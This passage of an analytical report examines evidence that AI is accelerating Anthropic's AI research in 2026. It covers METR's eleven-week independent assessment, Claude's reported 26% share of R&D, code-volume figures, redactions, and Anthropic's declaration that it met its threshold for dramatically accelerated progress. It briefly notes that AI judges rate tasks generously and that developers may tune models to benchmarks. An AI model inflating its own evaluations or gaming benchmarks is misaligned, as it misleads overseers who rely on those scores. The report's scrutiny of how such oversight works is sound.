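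The public sentence agreed with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.2 or 1.9, and would not have guessed that the company thought the factor might already be above 2. No measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

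### Claude's 26% and the 45-fold increase in code

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

This figure is more relevant than a count of lines because it measures who leads the work. But Anthropic's own models rated the tasks, and AI judges can be far more generous than people, as the Remote Labor Index showed. Claude's share also depends on the total number of projects. If people lead 74 projects, as they did before, and Claude leads 26 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have started, Claude's share is 26% even though it has taken over none of the work people were leading. Checking the estimate would require ratings of a random sample of the same tasks by people outside Anthropic, and some measure of how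 much each task mattered.

Anthropic also stated in its share prospectus that Claude made more than 90% of code contributions and that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Infobae reported both figures in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026).

If Anthropic measured output per engineer the same way as in June, the figure grew more than fivefold in one quarter, after growing about 40% the quarter before. Either agents suddenly began producing code in large amounts, or the company changed what it counts.

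Applying Kwa's formula to 45 gives an uplift of 6.7, but the result is no longer robust. The uplift runs from 3.7 to 12 over the range of *σ* in the table above, because the two effects that nearly cancel out at eight times don't do so at 45. The larger figure in the prospectus is therefore a worse guide to research speed than the smaller one from June.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

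Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff numbers, employee surveys and a forecast for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR therefore analyzed many scores that Anthropic had measured, a weaker check than testing the models itself.

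METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgment. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds the company's own benchmarks to public ones.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier period |
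|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, making almost two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. The earlier period began around the time of the speedup that Epoch had found in 2024, so the earlier pace was already faster than the pace in 2023.

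Depending on the analysis choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, which would mean progress had nearly tripled. This range is a better guide to how much is unknown than the usual 95% interval, which covers only the uncertainty within one analysis.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, in which case some of its recent rise isn't real and 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading. A third possibility is that Anthropic sped up more than its rivals.

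Epoch's public index provides a partial check. Its record score rose about 1.5 times as fast as usual between December 2025 and November 2026, close to METR's 1.4 for all developers, although the last record came out after METR had finished. The higher figure for Anthropic alone is harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. The faster trend becomes clear only with scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, which nobody else can test.

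Anthropic's own benchmarks are another possible source of error. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimize its models more for these tests, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch's. METR warns that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that the link between these tasks and broader abilities is uncertain.

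News reports left out some of these conditions. An Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opens by stating that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate is about scores on well-specified tasks. Epoch tested models on its staff's work and found that such scores can greatly overstate performance in a real job.

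### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably had more influence in late 2025, when the speedup began.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. That is close to the result if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. If AI instead accounts for 80% of the added pace, the speedup is 1.8. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the 80%.

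Doubling progress would require a much larger speedup of the researchers, 5.3 times according to Redwood's formula. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version, estimates four to nine times at first and perhaps ten by now, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Staff reports of a twelvefold uplift are roughly similar. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra's estimate and Redwood's formula both rest on guesses about how much labor matters compared with computing power, and the staff reports are informal.

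It would also be a large increase from Redwood's guess of 1.55 in the spring. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within about six months, or one of the estimates is badly wrong. METR reported that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers had described "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon. A system could still greatly speed up research if it did the programming and ran the experiments while people made the main decisions.

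According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Lifland and colleagues hadn't either. Even the most aggressive of their summer forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November. These expectations make wishful thinking a less likely explanation for METR's result, but they don't make errors in the data less likely.

### The redactions and METR's independence

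Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

This reason is plausible. The evidence METR said it couldn't describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which a rival could use to decide which research to copy or abandon. But according to Cotra, the redactions also covered METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup. They prevent readers from judging whether the evidence is as strong as METR thinks. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations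 were very uncertain about it.

The redactions are less damaging because METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk, so Anthropic could not hide an unwelcome conclusion even if it redacted the evidence for it.

METR also disclosed several facts that bear on its independence:

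- Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety research. METR had not reached any conclusion on this.
- One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or before it, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.
- METR's willingness to criticize redactions could affect whether companies give it access in future.

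Because the check was canceled, METR's inspection provides no evidence on whether safety research is keeping up. The estimate of pace didn't depend on that check, so the cancellation doesn't weaken it. The job offer is a modest concern, since the person declined it and someone else reviewed the work. METR's dependence on companies for access is harder to fix, because every company it might inspect can see how METR treated the last one.

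Lifland and colleagues cite METR's assessment as the biggest single reason for moving their forecasts of automated AI research forward to 2027, although they can't see the data METR used. If METR misread that data, their forecasts are wrong for the same reason, and they have no way to find out. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full version. A second evaluator with the same access could also repeat the analysis without publishing anything that would help a rival.

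### Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold

In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and thought the company had already met it.

On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The policy allows either basis, so the declaration was valid, but the basis Anthropic chose let it acknowledge the threshold without conceding that its current models had already doubled the pace.

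METR's estimate covered progress that had already happened, so the two organizations agreed that the threshold applied but didn't fully agree on why. Outsiders can't yet check Anthropic's expectations for unreleased models, but over the next year they can check whether its public models keep gaining points on Epoch's index about twice as fast as before October 2025.
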